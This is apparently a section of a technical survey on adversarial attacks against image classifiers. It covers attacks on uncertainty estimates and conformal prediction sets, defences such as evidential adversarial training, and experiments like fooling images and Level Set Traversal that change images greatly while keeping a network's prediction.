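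Suppose two runs both give the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous picture. The entropy of their average is 0.69, and the variance is 0 because the outputs are identical. If one run gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the entropy of the average is still 0.69, but the variance is 0.48. Ledda and colleagues use entropy to measure noise in the data and variance to measure lack of knowledge, but this example shows that the entropy of an average responds to both.

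### Uncertainty as an alarm

Researchers first hoped uncertainty scores would reveal ordinary attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites experiments in which adversarial examples for Bayesian networks tended to have high uncertainty. According to Ledda and colleagues, one detector based on dropout variance caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also lowered the variance. It evaded the detector 98% of the time but needed a large perturbation.

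In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found Bayesian neural networks highly vulnerable in three tasks: predicting labels, detecting adversarial images by their uncertainty, and detecting unfamiliar kinds of image. Even networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method that samples the distribution over weights, were easy to attack. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had called such networks inherently robust.

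### An attacker who ignores the answer

Ledda and colleagues consider an attacker who doesn't care whether the prediction is right. No image has a "correct" uncertainty to compare against, so they define the attacker's goal as breaking the statistical link between uncertainty and error. An underconfidence attack might make a doctor recheck correct predictions on tumour scans, while an overconfidence attack might make police trust a crowd count that is too low.

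They built and tested only overconfidence attacks:

- The minimum variance attack lowers $V$ directly.
- The auto-target attack raises the average probability of the likeliest wrong class.
- The stabilising attack raises the average probability of the likeliest class, whether it is right or wrong.
- A fourth attack targets DUQ, a method that assigns an image to the nearest class centre in feature space and uses the distance as its uncertainty. The attack moves the image's features towards that centre.

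The auto-target attack has to cross a decision boundary, so the variance first rises as the runs begin to give different labels, then falls once they consistently give the new one. An attacker who stops at the first wrong label therefore stops while uncertainty is still high. The stabilising attack reinforces the label the image already has, so it avoids the boundary and the rise in variance.

The main tests attacked ResNets on CIFAR-10 using PGD with 150 iterations and budgets of 1 to 8 brightness levels. The stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the other two attacks, and neither it nor the minimum variance attack reduced accuracy. The minimum variance attack has the weakness that it can leave entropy high, since runs that all give (0.5, 0.5) have zero variance.

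Deep ensembles were the easiest to attack. At 8 brightness steps, every attack cut the variance of a five-network ensemble to around $10^{-6}$, compared with around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout, although both had started at similar levels. A likely reason is that the ensemble's five networks are fixed, so the attacker can optimise against the same networks that will evaluate the image, whereas dropout draws new random runs each time. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more resistant.

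They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks were not trained on. Every prediction on those 900 is wrong, so a method with a good uncertainty score should reject them first. Without an attack, all the methods did this reasonably well. As the perturbation of the CIFAR-100 images grew, the methods began to reject the CIFAR-10 images first.

DUQ's uncertainty deteriorated quickly even under small perturbations, but larger ones didn't bring its accuracy to zero. Ledda and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images may be hard to move close to a class centre. The attack may also have been too short to use the larger budgets, since its ten steps of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 add up to only about 2.6 brightness levels.

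In a test on segmentation, where the network labels every pixel, the minimum variance attack failed to remove uncertainty along the edges of objects. An attack that pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually "background", lowered the uncertainty everywhere, but it did so by changing the object's label to background.

### Raising entropy on digits and lowering it on letters

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a small Bayesian neural network, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Such a network should be sure about digits and unsure about letters, since any digit it assigns to a letter is wrong. The attacks raised the entropy of its predictions on digits and lowered it on notMNIST, a set of pictures of the letters A to J.

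Their point attack moves the average probability vector towards a target vector $G$:

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \lVert \bar p(x') - G\rVert_2^2$$

To raise the entropy, $G$ gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. The gradient is a product of two averages over the network's random weights. The attacker estimates each average from a separate set of random draws, because using the same draws for both would bias the estimate of the product.

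The distribution attack minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a target distribution and $\bar p$. If the target puts all its probability on one class $c$, the divergence is $-\log \bar p_c$, which is also the loss of the stabilising attack when $c$ is the predicted class.

With an L2 budget of 0.5, the point attack raised the entropy on digits so much that it became nearly useless for telling digits from letters. That budget is equivalent to changing each of an image's 784 pixels by about 4.6 brightness steps. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but at the same budget it also nearly erased the difference. Arce and colleagues then kept only the lowest-entropy images from an equal mix of digits and letters. Before the attack, these were mostly digits, and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply regardless of how many images they kept.

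Both attacks raised entropy more easily than they lowered it. The two directions used different kinds of images, so this comparison can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of image type. Obadinma and colleagues used matched sets of images and similarly found that lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it, so direction probably explains at least part of the difference.

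In a linear regression that assumes the noise is the same for every input, an attacker can change only the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. When Arce and colleagues fitted such a model to 1,000 points, nearly all the predictive variance came from the constant noise, so changing the input had little effect. With only ten points, the attack raised the variance by moving the input away from the training data. An image classifier lacks this protection because its noise estimate also varies from image to image.

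### How a prediction set is built and how it grows

Suppose a user wants prediction sets that contain the right label 80% of the time and has nine labelled images for calibration. The classifier gives the right labels of these images probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. With $n$ images and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th largest of these probabilities. Here $n = 9$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, so the cut-off is the eighth largest, 0.30. The set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30.

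| Version of the cat picture | Probabilities (cat, fox, dog) | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | {cat} |
| Flattened | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | {cat, fox, dog} |
| "Fox" by a hair | 0.404, 0.447, 0.149 | {cat, fox} |
| "Fox" with near certainty | 0.002, 0.991, 0.007 | {fox} |

The flattened picture harms availability because its prediction set contains every label, including the right one. The picture confidently classified as "fox" has a short prediction set that omits the right label, which harms integrity.

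*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), which concerns network traffic, gives the general argument for this loss of coverage. A label's score rises as its probability falls. Let $F_{\mathrm{clean}}(s)$ be the share of clean inputs whose correct label has a score of at most $s$, and $F_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ the same share under attack. A cut-off $\hat q$ chosen on clean data gives a coverage of $F_{\mathrm{clean}}(\hat q) \approx 1-\alpha$ on clean inputs but only $F_{\mathrm{adv}}(\hat q)$ on attacked ones. Coverage on attacked inputs can fall to zero as the attacker lowers the correct label's probability.

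A defender can restore coverage by calibrating on attacked images. Suppose the attack reduces the nine calibration values to 0.60, 0.41, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.05, 0.02, 0.002 and 0.001. The cut-off drops to 0.002, and every picture in the table, including the clean one, gets all three labels. The sets again contain the right label as often as promised, but they are useless because they don't rule out any label.

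### The Optimal Size Attack

Bao and colleagues designed an attack to enlarge prediction sets. The size of a set is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. They replace it with a soft set size, in which each class counts as a fraction between 0 and 1:

$$M_T(x;\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_k(x)-\tau}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A class whose logit is far above the cut-off $\tau$ adds nearly 1 to the sum $M_T$, and a class far below it adds nearly 0. As the temperature $T$ shrinks, $M_T$ approaches the true size of the prediction set. Because $\tau$ is unknown, the attack substitutes the correct class's logit and uses gradient ascent to increase $M_T$ within the budget.

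With that substitution and $T=1$, the clean cat picture has a soft size of 0.89, the flattened one 1.43 and the confident "fox" 2.23. The attacker would therefore choose the confident "fox", even though it gets a set with only one label if the defender calibrates on clean images. It gets a large set only if calibration on attacked images has lowered the cut-off, so the defender's choice of calibration images determines whether the attack harms availability or integrity.

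Bao and colleagues attacked the calibration images as well as the test images, so coverage stayed near its 90% target and the damage appeared in the sizes. All their networks had some form of adversarial training. TRADES is a version that also penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy, and MART is one that emphasises misclassified images. These are the average set sizes on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness steps:

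| Training | Size, clean | Size, PGD | Size, Optimal Size Attack | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Optimal Size Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On FGSM images | 2.00 | 7.06 | 7.29 | 72.8% | 30.2% |
| On PGD images | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.19 | 5.40 | 81.7% | 35.1% |
| On Optimal Size images | 1.24 | 3.24 | 3.11 | 89.2% | 57.9% |

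The special attack enlarged the prediction sets only slightly more than ordinary PGD did, and slightly less on the network trained to resist the special attack. This fits the attack's objective, which is close to the rank of the correct label, because ordinary PGD already pushes that label far down the ranking. The special attack also changed many top labels, as the accuracy columns show.

Training on the attack's own images gave the smallest prediction sets on CIFAR-10, but the PGD-trained network in the comparison was weak. It classified under half of the clean images correctly, whereas Sournac and colleagues got 85% from a larger network with the same kind of training. On CIFAR-100, the new training's sets were barely smaller than those from TRADES, averaging 32.1 labels against 32.3, and under PGD they were larger. The new training took about two and a half times as long as PGD training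 on CIFAR-10.

### Set sizes under ordinary attacks

Ordinary attacks make the prediction sets of undefended networks almost useless. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested three ways of building sets. On clean images, the average set held 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Under PGD, it held nearly all of the 10 or 100 labels, while coverage stayed on target because they had attacked the calibration images too. They acknowledge that this assumes the defender knows the attack in advance.

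Adversarial training made prediction sets under attack considerably smaller, but higher accuracy didn't always mean smaller sets. The table gives average set sizes under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong label-flipping attacks, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Classes | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.54 (47.8%) | 2.49 (50.5%) | 3.07 (48.7%) |
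| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.29 (24.9%) | 12.22 (26.3%) | 15.26 (27.4%) |
| Caltech-256 | 257 | 23.73 (43.4%) | 22.82 (43.7%) | 28.89 (44.6%) |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 17.75 (23.3%) | 22.29 (22.3%) | 25.01 (24.0%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both TRADES and MART often raise accuracy and enlarge the sets. In these figures, MART did both on all four datasets, but TRADES enlarged the sets only on the bird dataset, where it also lowered accuracy. Accuracy and set size can diverge because accuracy depends only on how often the right label comes first, while the set size needed for 90% coverage also depends on how poorly the right label scores on harder images.

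An attack that lowers accuracy more than another can still enlarge prediction sets less. On CIFAR-100, the network with standard adversarial training had sets of 14.3 labels under AutoAttack but 23.8 under PGD with 100 steps. This is probably because AutoAttack, in its standard form, returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack flips the label, whereas PGD perturbs every image and keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. An attack that maximised entropy directly also gave 23.8 labels, so targeting uncertainty did not enlarge the sets any further than PGD did here.

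To shrink the sets, Liu and colleagues gave more weight in training to images whose correct label ranked near the top but not first. This cut the CIFAR-100 sets under AutoAttack from 14.29 labels to 11.61 and the Caltech-256 sets from 23.73 to 18.54, but it also lowered accuracy. Penalising entropy during training cut the CIFAR-100 sets less, to 13.29 labels.

A defender seldom knows how strong an attack will be. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, varied the attack strength separately for calibration and test images. Coverage fell as the test attack grew stronger and rose with the strength used in calibration. By calibrating at a chosen strength, they kept coverage between 88% and 92% over a range of test strengths. But a defender who prepares for a stronger attack than the one that occurs will produce larger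 prediction sets than necessary, which reduces availability even if the attacker alters no images. Their experiments used single-step FGSM, and a stronger attack with the same perturbation budget could push coverage lower.

Qian and Xing also found much smaller prediction sets after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet. They attribute this partly to higher entropy in the outputs. Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against that explanation, since their entropy penalty lowered the entropy and the sets became smaller.

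### Defences for systems that can decline

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives a reason to expect ordinary adversarial training to protect uncertainty scores too. Entropy rises near a decision boundary, so training that makes boundaries hard to reach should also make entropy hard to raise. With more than two classes, however, entropy only roughly tracks closeness to a boundary. The logits (1.00, 0.99, −5) are almost on a boundary, but their entropy is 0.70, lower than the 0.83 of the clean cat picture, whose margin is 1. The argument also covers only attacks that raise uncertainty, so it doesn't apply to the stabilising attack.

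In July 2026, Sournac and colleagues proposed evidential adversarial training, which trains the uncertainty along with the label. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class. Adding 1 gives $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its mean supplies the prediction:

$$\bar\pi_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

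Here $S$ is the total strength of the evidence. The values (9, 2, 1) and (90, 20, 10) give the same class probabilities, but the second set expresses much more certainty about them. Each training step works as follows:

1. PGD searches for a perturbation that changes the vector $\log \alpha$ as much as possible.
2. One part of the loss rewards evidence for the right class on the clean image and penalises evidence for wrong ones.
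3. The other part penalises the difference between $\log \alpha$ on the clean image and on the perturbed one.

If no entry of $\log\alpha$ moves by more than $\rho$, no class probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$, or about 22% for $\rho = 0.1$. Training encourages a small $\rho$ but doesn't guarantee one. The system declines when the entropy of $\bar\pi$ is too high, so the strength $S$ has no direct effect on the decision.

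The main measure is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalised risk is the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong, and AUGRC averages it over all levels of coverage. AUGRC is lowest when the system accepts every correctly classified image before any misclassified one, which gives $e^2/2$ for a classifier with error rate $e$. The last column of the table shows this minimum for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 brightness steps. All values are in percent.

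| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked AUGRC | Minimum at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 12.32 | 11.70 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9 | 55.9 | 11.26 | 9.75 |
| Improved KL training | 85.0 | 56.2 | 11.27 | 9.60 |
| Evidential adversarial training | 88.2 | 55.4 | 10.70 | 9.95 |

The evidential method had the lowest AUGRC, 0.75 points above its minimum. Standard adversarial training was 0.62 points above its own minimum, so it ordered its answers about as well, and its higher AUGRC came from lower accuracy. The other two methods were more accurate under attack but ordered their answers less well. The evidential method's advantage is combining high accuracy with good ordering.

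The gain doesn't seem to come from attacking the evidence during training. When Sournac and colleagues used a training attack that raised the ordinary cross-entropy loss instead, the AUGRC averaged over clean and attacked images improved slightly, from 6.67 to 6.38. Removing the penalty on changes in $\log\alpha$ cut average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%.

Even with good defences, users must choose between keeping the old rejection threshold, which lets through more errors, and tightening it, which rejects most images. With another form of data augmentation, three of the competing methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images at an error rate of 5%. The evidential method answered more at that error rate, but AutoAttack makes it easier to rank correct answers above errors, because the images it fails to flip keep the confidence they had before the attack.

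### Which attacks hold the label

Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE keeps the predicted label unchanged by discarding any step that changes it. The attacks described here do not include this check.

| Attack | Main harm | What happens to the top label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | Integrity | May change; accuracy held steady on CIFAR-10 |
| Stabilising | Integrity | May change, though the attack reinforces it |
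| Auto-target | Integrity | Meant to change |
| Raising entropy on digits | Availability | May change |
| Lowering entropy on letters | Integrity | May change, but no label is right |
| Optimal Size Attack | Availability if the defender calibrates on attacked images, otherwise integrity | Often changes |

The stabilising attack gives the clearest evidence about decision regions. A successful attack usually ends deeper inside the region where it began, because no other class can overtake the top class once its average probability passes one half. On the ensemble, a single perturbation of at most 8 brightness steps made five separately trained networks agree almost completely. Their regions must therefore overlap near ordinary photographs, and some directions lead deeper into all five at once.

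The results on unfamiliar images show that a network's confidence can be high even far from its training data. A network trained on ten classes assigns every CIFAR-100 image to one of those classes, and changing the pixels of many such images by a few brightness levels can raise its confidence above its level on some familiar photographs.

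## Experiments that change the image greatly and keep the prediction

Without a limit on perturbation size, an attacker can search for images that produce the same output but show nothing recognizable or plainly show something else. This lets the attacker explore parts of a decision region that small perturbations never reach.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that mean nothing to people but that a network labels with near certainty. They started from random pixels or simple patterns instead of a photograph, so there was no earlier prediction to preserve. Their main method, an evolutionary algorithm, needs only the network's scores:

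1. For each class, store the image with the highest confidence found so far.
2. Pick one of the stored images and change it at random.
3. Run the network on the new image.
4. If the new image beats the stored image for any class, put it in that image's place.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" reports results for two ways of describing an image. The first uses a separate number for every pixel value, and the resulting images looked like television static. The second uses a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and it produced regular patterns, often with symmetry and repetition.

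On LeNet, a small digit classifier, static reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, static reached a median confidence of only 21.6% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% for 45 of them. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 generations.

Many of the patterns contained some feature of their class. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly. This suggests that the network adds up evidence from local features without using the overall shape.

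Several networks share some of these features. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on the label of about 64% of the patterns evolved on one of them. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, agreement was 17% to 21%, far above the 0.1% expected by chance. When three networks were averaged, the patterns still reached 90% confidence for 231 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that these networks learn to separate the classes but don't learn which images are likely to occur. In a space with so many dimensions, the region for a class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy. The network can then give high confidence to an image deep inside that region, even if it doesn't resemble any of the training images.

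### Keeping the logits and swapping the rest of the image

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) changed real images while keeping every output score, or logit, exactly the same. An ordinary classifier discards most of the information in an image before it produces the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues instead built an invertible network, which discards nothing. Its output has as many numbers as the image, and running the network backwards recovers the image exactly. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, 1,000 of the output numbers are the logits, $z_s$. The other 149,528, called nuisance variables, $z_n$, have no effect on the label.

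With such a network $F$, an attacker can combine two pictures:

1. Run picture A through the network and keep its logits.
2. Run picture B through the network and keep its nuisance variables.
3. Join the two and run the network backwards: $x^* = F^{-1}(z_s^A,\, z_n^B)$.

Invertibility guarantees that $x^*$ exists, but not that it looks like a recognizable image. In the experiments on handwritten digits and ImageNet, $x^*$ looked like picture B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but the network gave it exactly the logits of picture A. Confidence, ranking, entropy and softmax-based prediction sets are all computed from the logits, so none of them could reveal the swap.

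The invertible network had an ImageNet error of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so it wasn't unusually weak for its time. Ordinary networks can't be run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 by using gradient descent to change one picture until its logits approximately matched those of another. After 3,000 steps, this produced the same kind of image, which shows that the weakness isn't limited to invertible networks.

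They also point out that $x^*$ is an adversarial example in two ways. It shows something different from A but gets the same label, and it shows the same thing as B but gets a different label. If $x^*$ is very close to B, a standard targeted attack on B could have found a similar image. We therefore can't tell from the image alone whether the network responds too little to the change from A or too much to the change from B.

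### How training leaves features unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Their argument uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. An invertible network loses nothing, so its two sets of outputs together contain everything the image $x$ reveals about the label $y$:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s)$$

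Cross-entropy training increases the first term, the information in the logits. Once the logits predict the training labels well, the loss does not reward the use of further evidence, and it never penalises a second copy of the evidence in $z_n$. This does no harm on ordinary images, where all the clues point to the same class, but an attacker can make the clues conflict.

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example that has three features. The right answer depends on features 1 and 2, but a classifier gets every training example right using features 1 and 3. Changing feature 3 flips the prediction without changing the right answer, as in an ordinary attack. Changing feature 2 changes the right answer, but the prediction stays the same because the classifier doesn't use that feature.

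A classifier can have high test accuracy and still ignore a feature that matters to the task. Jacobsen and colleagues considered the task of telling which of two spheres with different radii a point lies on. A rule that ignores the last coordinate can be right on every test point, since one coordinate among many adds little to a point's distance from the centre. But an attacker can move every inner point to the outer sphere by changing only that coordinate, and the rule's predictions will stay the same.

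The nuisance variables in Jacobsen and colleagues' digit network held plenty of evidence about the digit that the network's predictions didn't use. A separate classifier trained only on these variables misread 0.34% of test digits, slightly below the 0.39% error from the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss so that the main network also learned to make this second classifier fail. The error from the logits was almost unchanged at 0.38%, while the error from the nuisance variables rose to 27.7%. Swapping nuisance variables now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

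They conclude that the new loss removed most of the label information from the nuisance variables. Yet a classifier's accuracy of 72% on ten digits is far above the 10% expected from guessing. Their theorem about the new loss assumes that no label information remains, so it doesn't strictly cover this network.

In another test, each training digit had one extra pixel whose position revealed the class, but the test digits lacked this pixel. A ResNet with almost no training errors misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. This fits the argument that cross-entropy training can leave a digit's shape largely unused, although few real datasets contain a feature that predicts the class so perfectly.

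If missing features are the cause, defences against small perturbations should do little. Tang and colleagues tested this with a generative model, which draws an image from a short code. They adjusted the code until the picture changed class while the attacked network's output stayed the same. In one case a "4" turned into a "5" and the classifier still gave "4" a probability of 99.4%. They also changed the apparent gender of 1,000 faces while trying to keep a face recogniser classifying each pair as the same person. Thirty annotators helped judge the results, and the average success rate was 69.8%.

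One defence compares the network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy. At one setting, it flagged 78% to 98% of digits from four small-perturbation attacks but only 12% of Tang and colleagues' digits, close to the 10% it flagged among clean digits. Retraining the face recogniser on PGD images also helped little, since the retrained network handled only 14% of the new images correctly. Retraining on images from Tang and colleagues' attack raised this to 55%. All these images came from attacks on the original network, so attacking the retrained networks directly would probably have lowered both figures.

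### From a photograph to noise

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2022) used a simpler method, an ordinary gradient attack run in reverse. The attack takes large steps that lower the loss on the correct label, which changes the image beyond recognition but strengthens the network's prediction of that label. Borji's definition requires the distance from the original image to exceed a threshold, chosen so that a person would not recognise the picture.

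An attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, kept a digit classifier's label the same on about 75% of images with one step and on more than 99% with five. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, but both classifiers were weak, with test accuracies of about 95% on the digits and 61% on CIFAR-10. Borji reported human accuracy on the altered digits as zero but did not test any people.

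Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to ImageNet networks and stated it as the mirror image of the standard attack:

$$\min_{x'} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert \ge \delta$$

They used 1,000 photographs that four networks all classified correctly, and counted an attack as a success if the network kept its label. On Inception v3, success was close to 100% for sizes $\delta$ below 2,000, where the main outlines were still recognisable. By 5,000 the pictures were badly blurred. At the largest size, 10,000, the success rates were:

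| Type of step | 250 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 81% | 97% |
| Sign of the gradient, with momentum | 92% | 92% |
| Gradient scaled to a fixed L2 length | 65% | 92% |
| Gradient scaled to a fixed L2 length, with momentum | 87% | 95% |

Momentum carries over part of each earlier step. Giving the accumulated steps more weight raised the success rate of both momentum versions to 99% with only 250 steps, so most failures at the largest size came from the search and don't mark the edge of the decision region.

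The perturbation sizes are hard to interpret. A pixel value between 0 and 255 can't change by 10,000. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that after $N$ steps of length $\delta/N$, the final distance may be smaller than $\delta$. So $\delta$ is closer to the length of the path than to the distance between the original and final images. Their update formulas also don't return pixel values to the valid range.

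Other networks almost never gave these images the same label. At the largest size, the highest rate for any pair was 3.8%. Nguyen and colleagues' patterns got the same label from other networks much more often, probably because many networks use features such as a grid of buttons, whereas the noise follows the gradients of one network.

### Why noise is weak evidence

Nie and colleagues conclude that decision boundaries should contract to exclude such distant images. But a standard classifier's regions can't all contract, because it has no "none of these" option and must assign every image to a class on its list. A noise image excluded from one class's region falls in another's. Since no label on the list is right for noise, keeping the old label isn't clearly worse than changing it.

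High confidence in noise is a better reason for concern, because the network could have spread its probability evenly. But it can be a side effect of the network's form. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this happens almost always in networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. If we multiply an image $x$ by a growing number $t$, such a network eventually behaves like a single linear function, $z(tx) = t\,Vx + a$. The gap between two classes' logits is then

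$$t\,(V_i - V_j)^\top x + (a_i - a_j),$$

where $V_i$ is the row of $V$ for class $i$. The gap usually grows in proportion to $t$, and the confidence approaches 1 whatever the image shows. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, pictures can't go all the way to this limit, because their pixel values are bounded. Images with values outside the valid range could get closer to it.

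One defence is to give the classifier an extra class for noise. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with their patterns as a 1,001st class, and its median confidence on newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Part of the gain came from the network recognising how the patterns were drawn, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn the same way into the extra class. On digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially constructed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, but fooling images can be closer to the data than that.

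A recognisable picture of another class is stronger evidence, because the right label is on the list and the network doesn't choose it.

### Level Set Traversal

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a way to reach such pictures in ordinary networks. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a source photograph, such as a goose, and moves towards a target photograph, such as a terrier, while the confidence in "goose" stays high. It resembles walking towards a landmark across a hillside without going up or down. Each iteration has these steps:

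1. Compute the difference $\Delta x = x_{\text{target}} - x$ between the target and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on the source's label.
3. Remove the part of $\Delta x$ that lies along $g$:
$$\Delta x_\perp = \Delta x - \frac{g^\top \Delta x}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\, g$$
4. Move the image by 1% of $\Delta x_\perp$.
5. Take a tiny step against $g$, changing each value by at most half a brightness step, to recover any lost confidence.
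6. Stop if the confidence is more than 0.2 below that of the source photograph. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

The third step works because the loss changes to first order only along the gradient. The image space has 150,528 dimensions, which leaves 150,527 independent directions in which a small step barely changes the loss. This is true of any smooth classifier, so large level sets are unsurprising, as Balasubramanian and colleagues say, but it is still important to know which images those sets contain.

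The sources were about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with five targets from other classes. The networks were ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S. One version of each had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training with a budget of 4 brightness steps. The table gives the difference between the final image and the target in brightness steps, followed by the average confidence in the source's class.

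| Network | Typical difference (root mean square) | Largest difference | Confidence, source photograph | Confidence, straight path | Confidence, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7 | 190 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 3 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 12 | 209 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

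The straight path runs from the source photograph to the final image. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled 66 points across the triangle, whose corners are the source photograph and two final images.

On the normally trained ResNet-50, the final image was almost indistinguishable from the target but still classified as "goose", which also makes it an ordinary adversarial example of the target, like Jacobsen and colleagues' pictures. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its L2 distance from the target was about 3, more than six times the average that Zhang and Wu needed to force one chosen label on a ResNet-50. Targeted attacks had therefore already shown that images classified as "goose" can be this close to photographs of other things.

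### The straight paths

The new finding by Balasubramanian and colleagues is that the network stays confident along the whole straight line from the source image, a real goose, to their final image. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence stayed close to 1 throughout. They compared this with a standard targeted attack, which perturbs the terrier image until the network outputs "goose". On the line from the real goose to the perturbed image, the median confidence was high at both ends but fell to nearly zero in between.

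Their measurements suggest that the algorithm moves the image almost straight towards the target. They call it surprising, though, that a straight line works, since the algorithm is free to curve. If the third step removed nothing, each iteration would cover 1% of the remaining distance, and every hundred iterations would leave 37% of it. The measured differences from the target after 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations were 0.141, 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008, which is close to that rate. The part along the gradient, which the third step removes, must therefore be tiny.

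The tiny steps against the gradient seem to be the main reason the confidence stays high. Without them, the final images differed from the target by 0.093 on average instead of 0.008, presumably because many searches hit the confidence limit early. With steps a tenth of the usual size, the final images again came within 0.007 of the target. Unlike an ordinary targeted attack, which fits its perturbation to the terrier alone, Level Set Traversal builds up its perturbation over a series of blends of goose and terrier, which may be why the perturbation works on all of them.

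Two images can lie in the same connected region even if confidence dips along the straight line between them, because a slightly curved path may avoid the dip. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found that images with similar predictions are generally connected, and that in trained networks the path is usually close to straight. They conjecture that these connections result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and exist even in untrained networks. If they are right, the paths aren't a fault specific to training, although training may still affect which classes the paths connect.

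### Normal and adversarially trained networks

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks respond even less to large changes. Their main evidence is that the average confidence over the triangles on ResNet-50 was 0.83 with adversarial training and 0.56 without. However, the triangles had different corners, because the adversarially trained network's final images stayed further from their targets. A triangle that stops short of the other classes should more easily have high confidence throughout.

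In the tests with fewer iterations, the normally trained ResNet-50's triangle confidence was between 0.61 and 0.70 when its final images were about as far from their targets as the adversarially trained network's. By this rough comparison, the difference in distance explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

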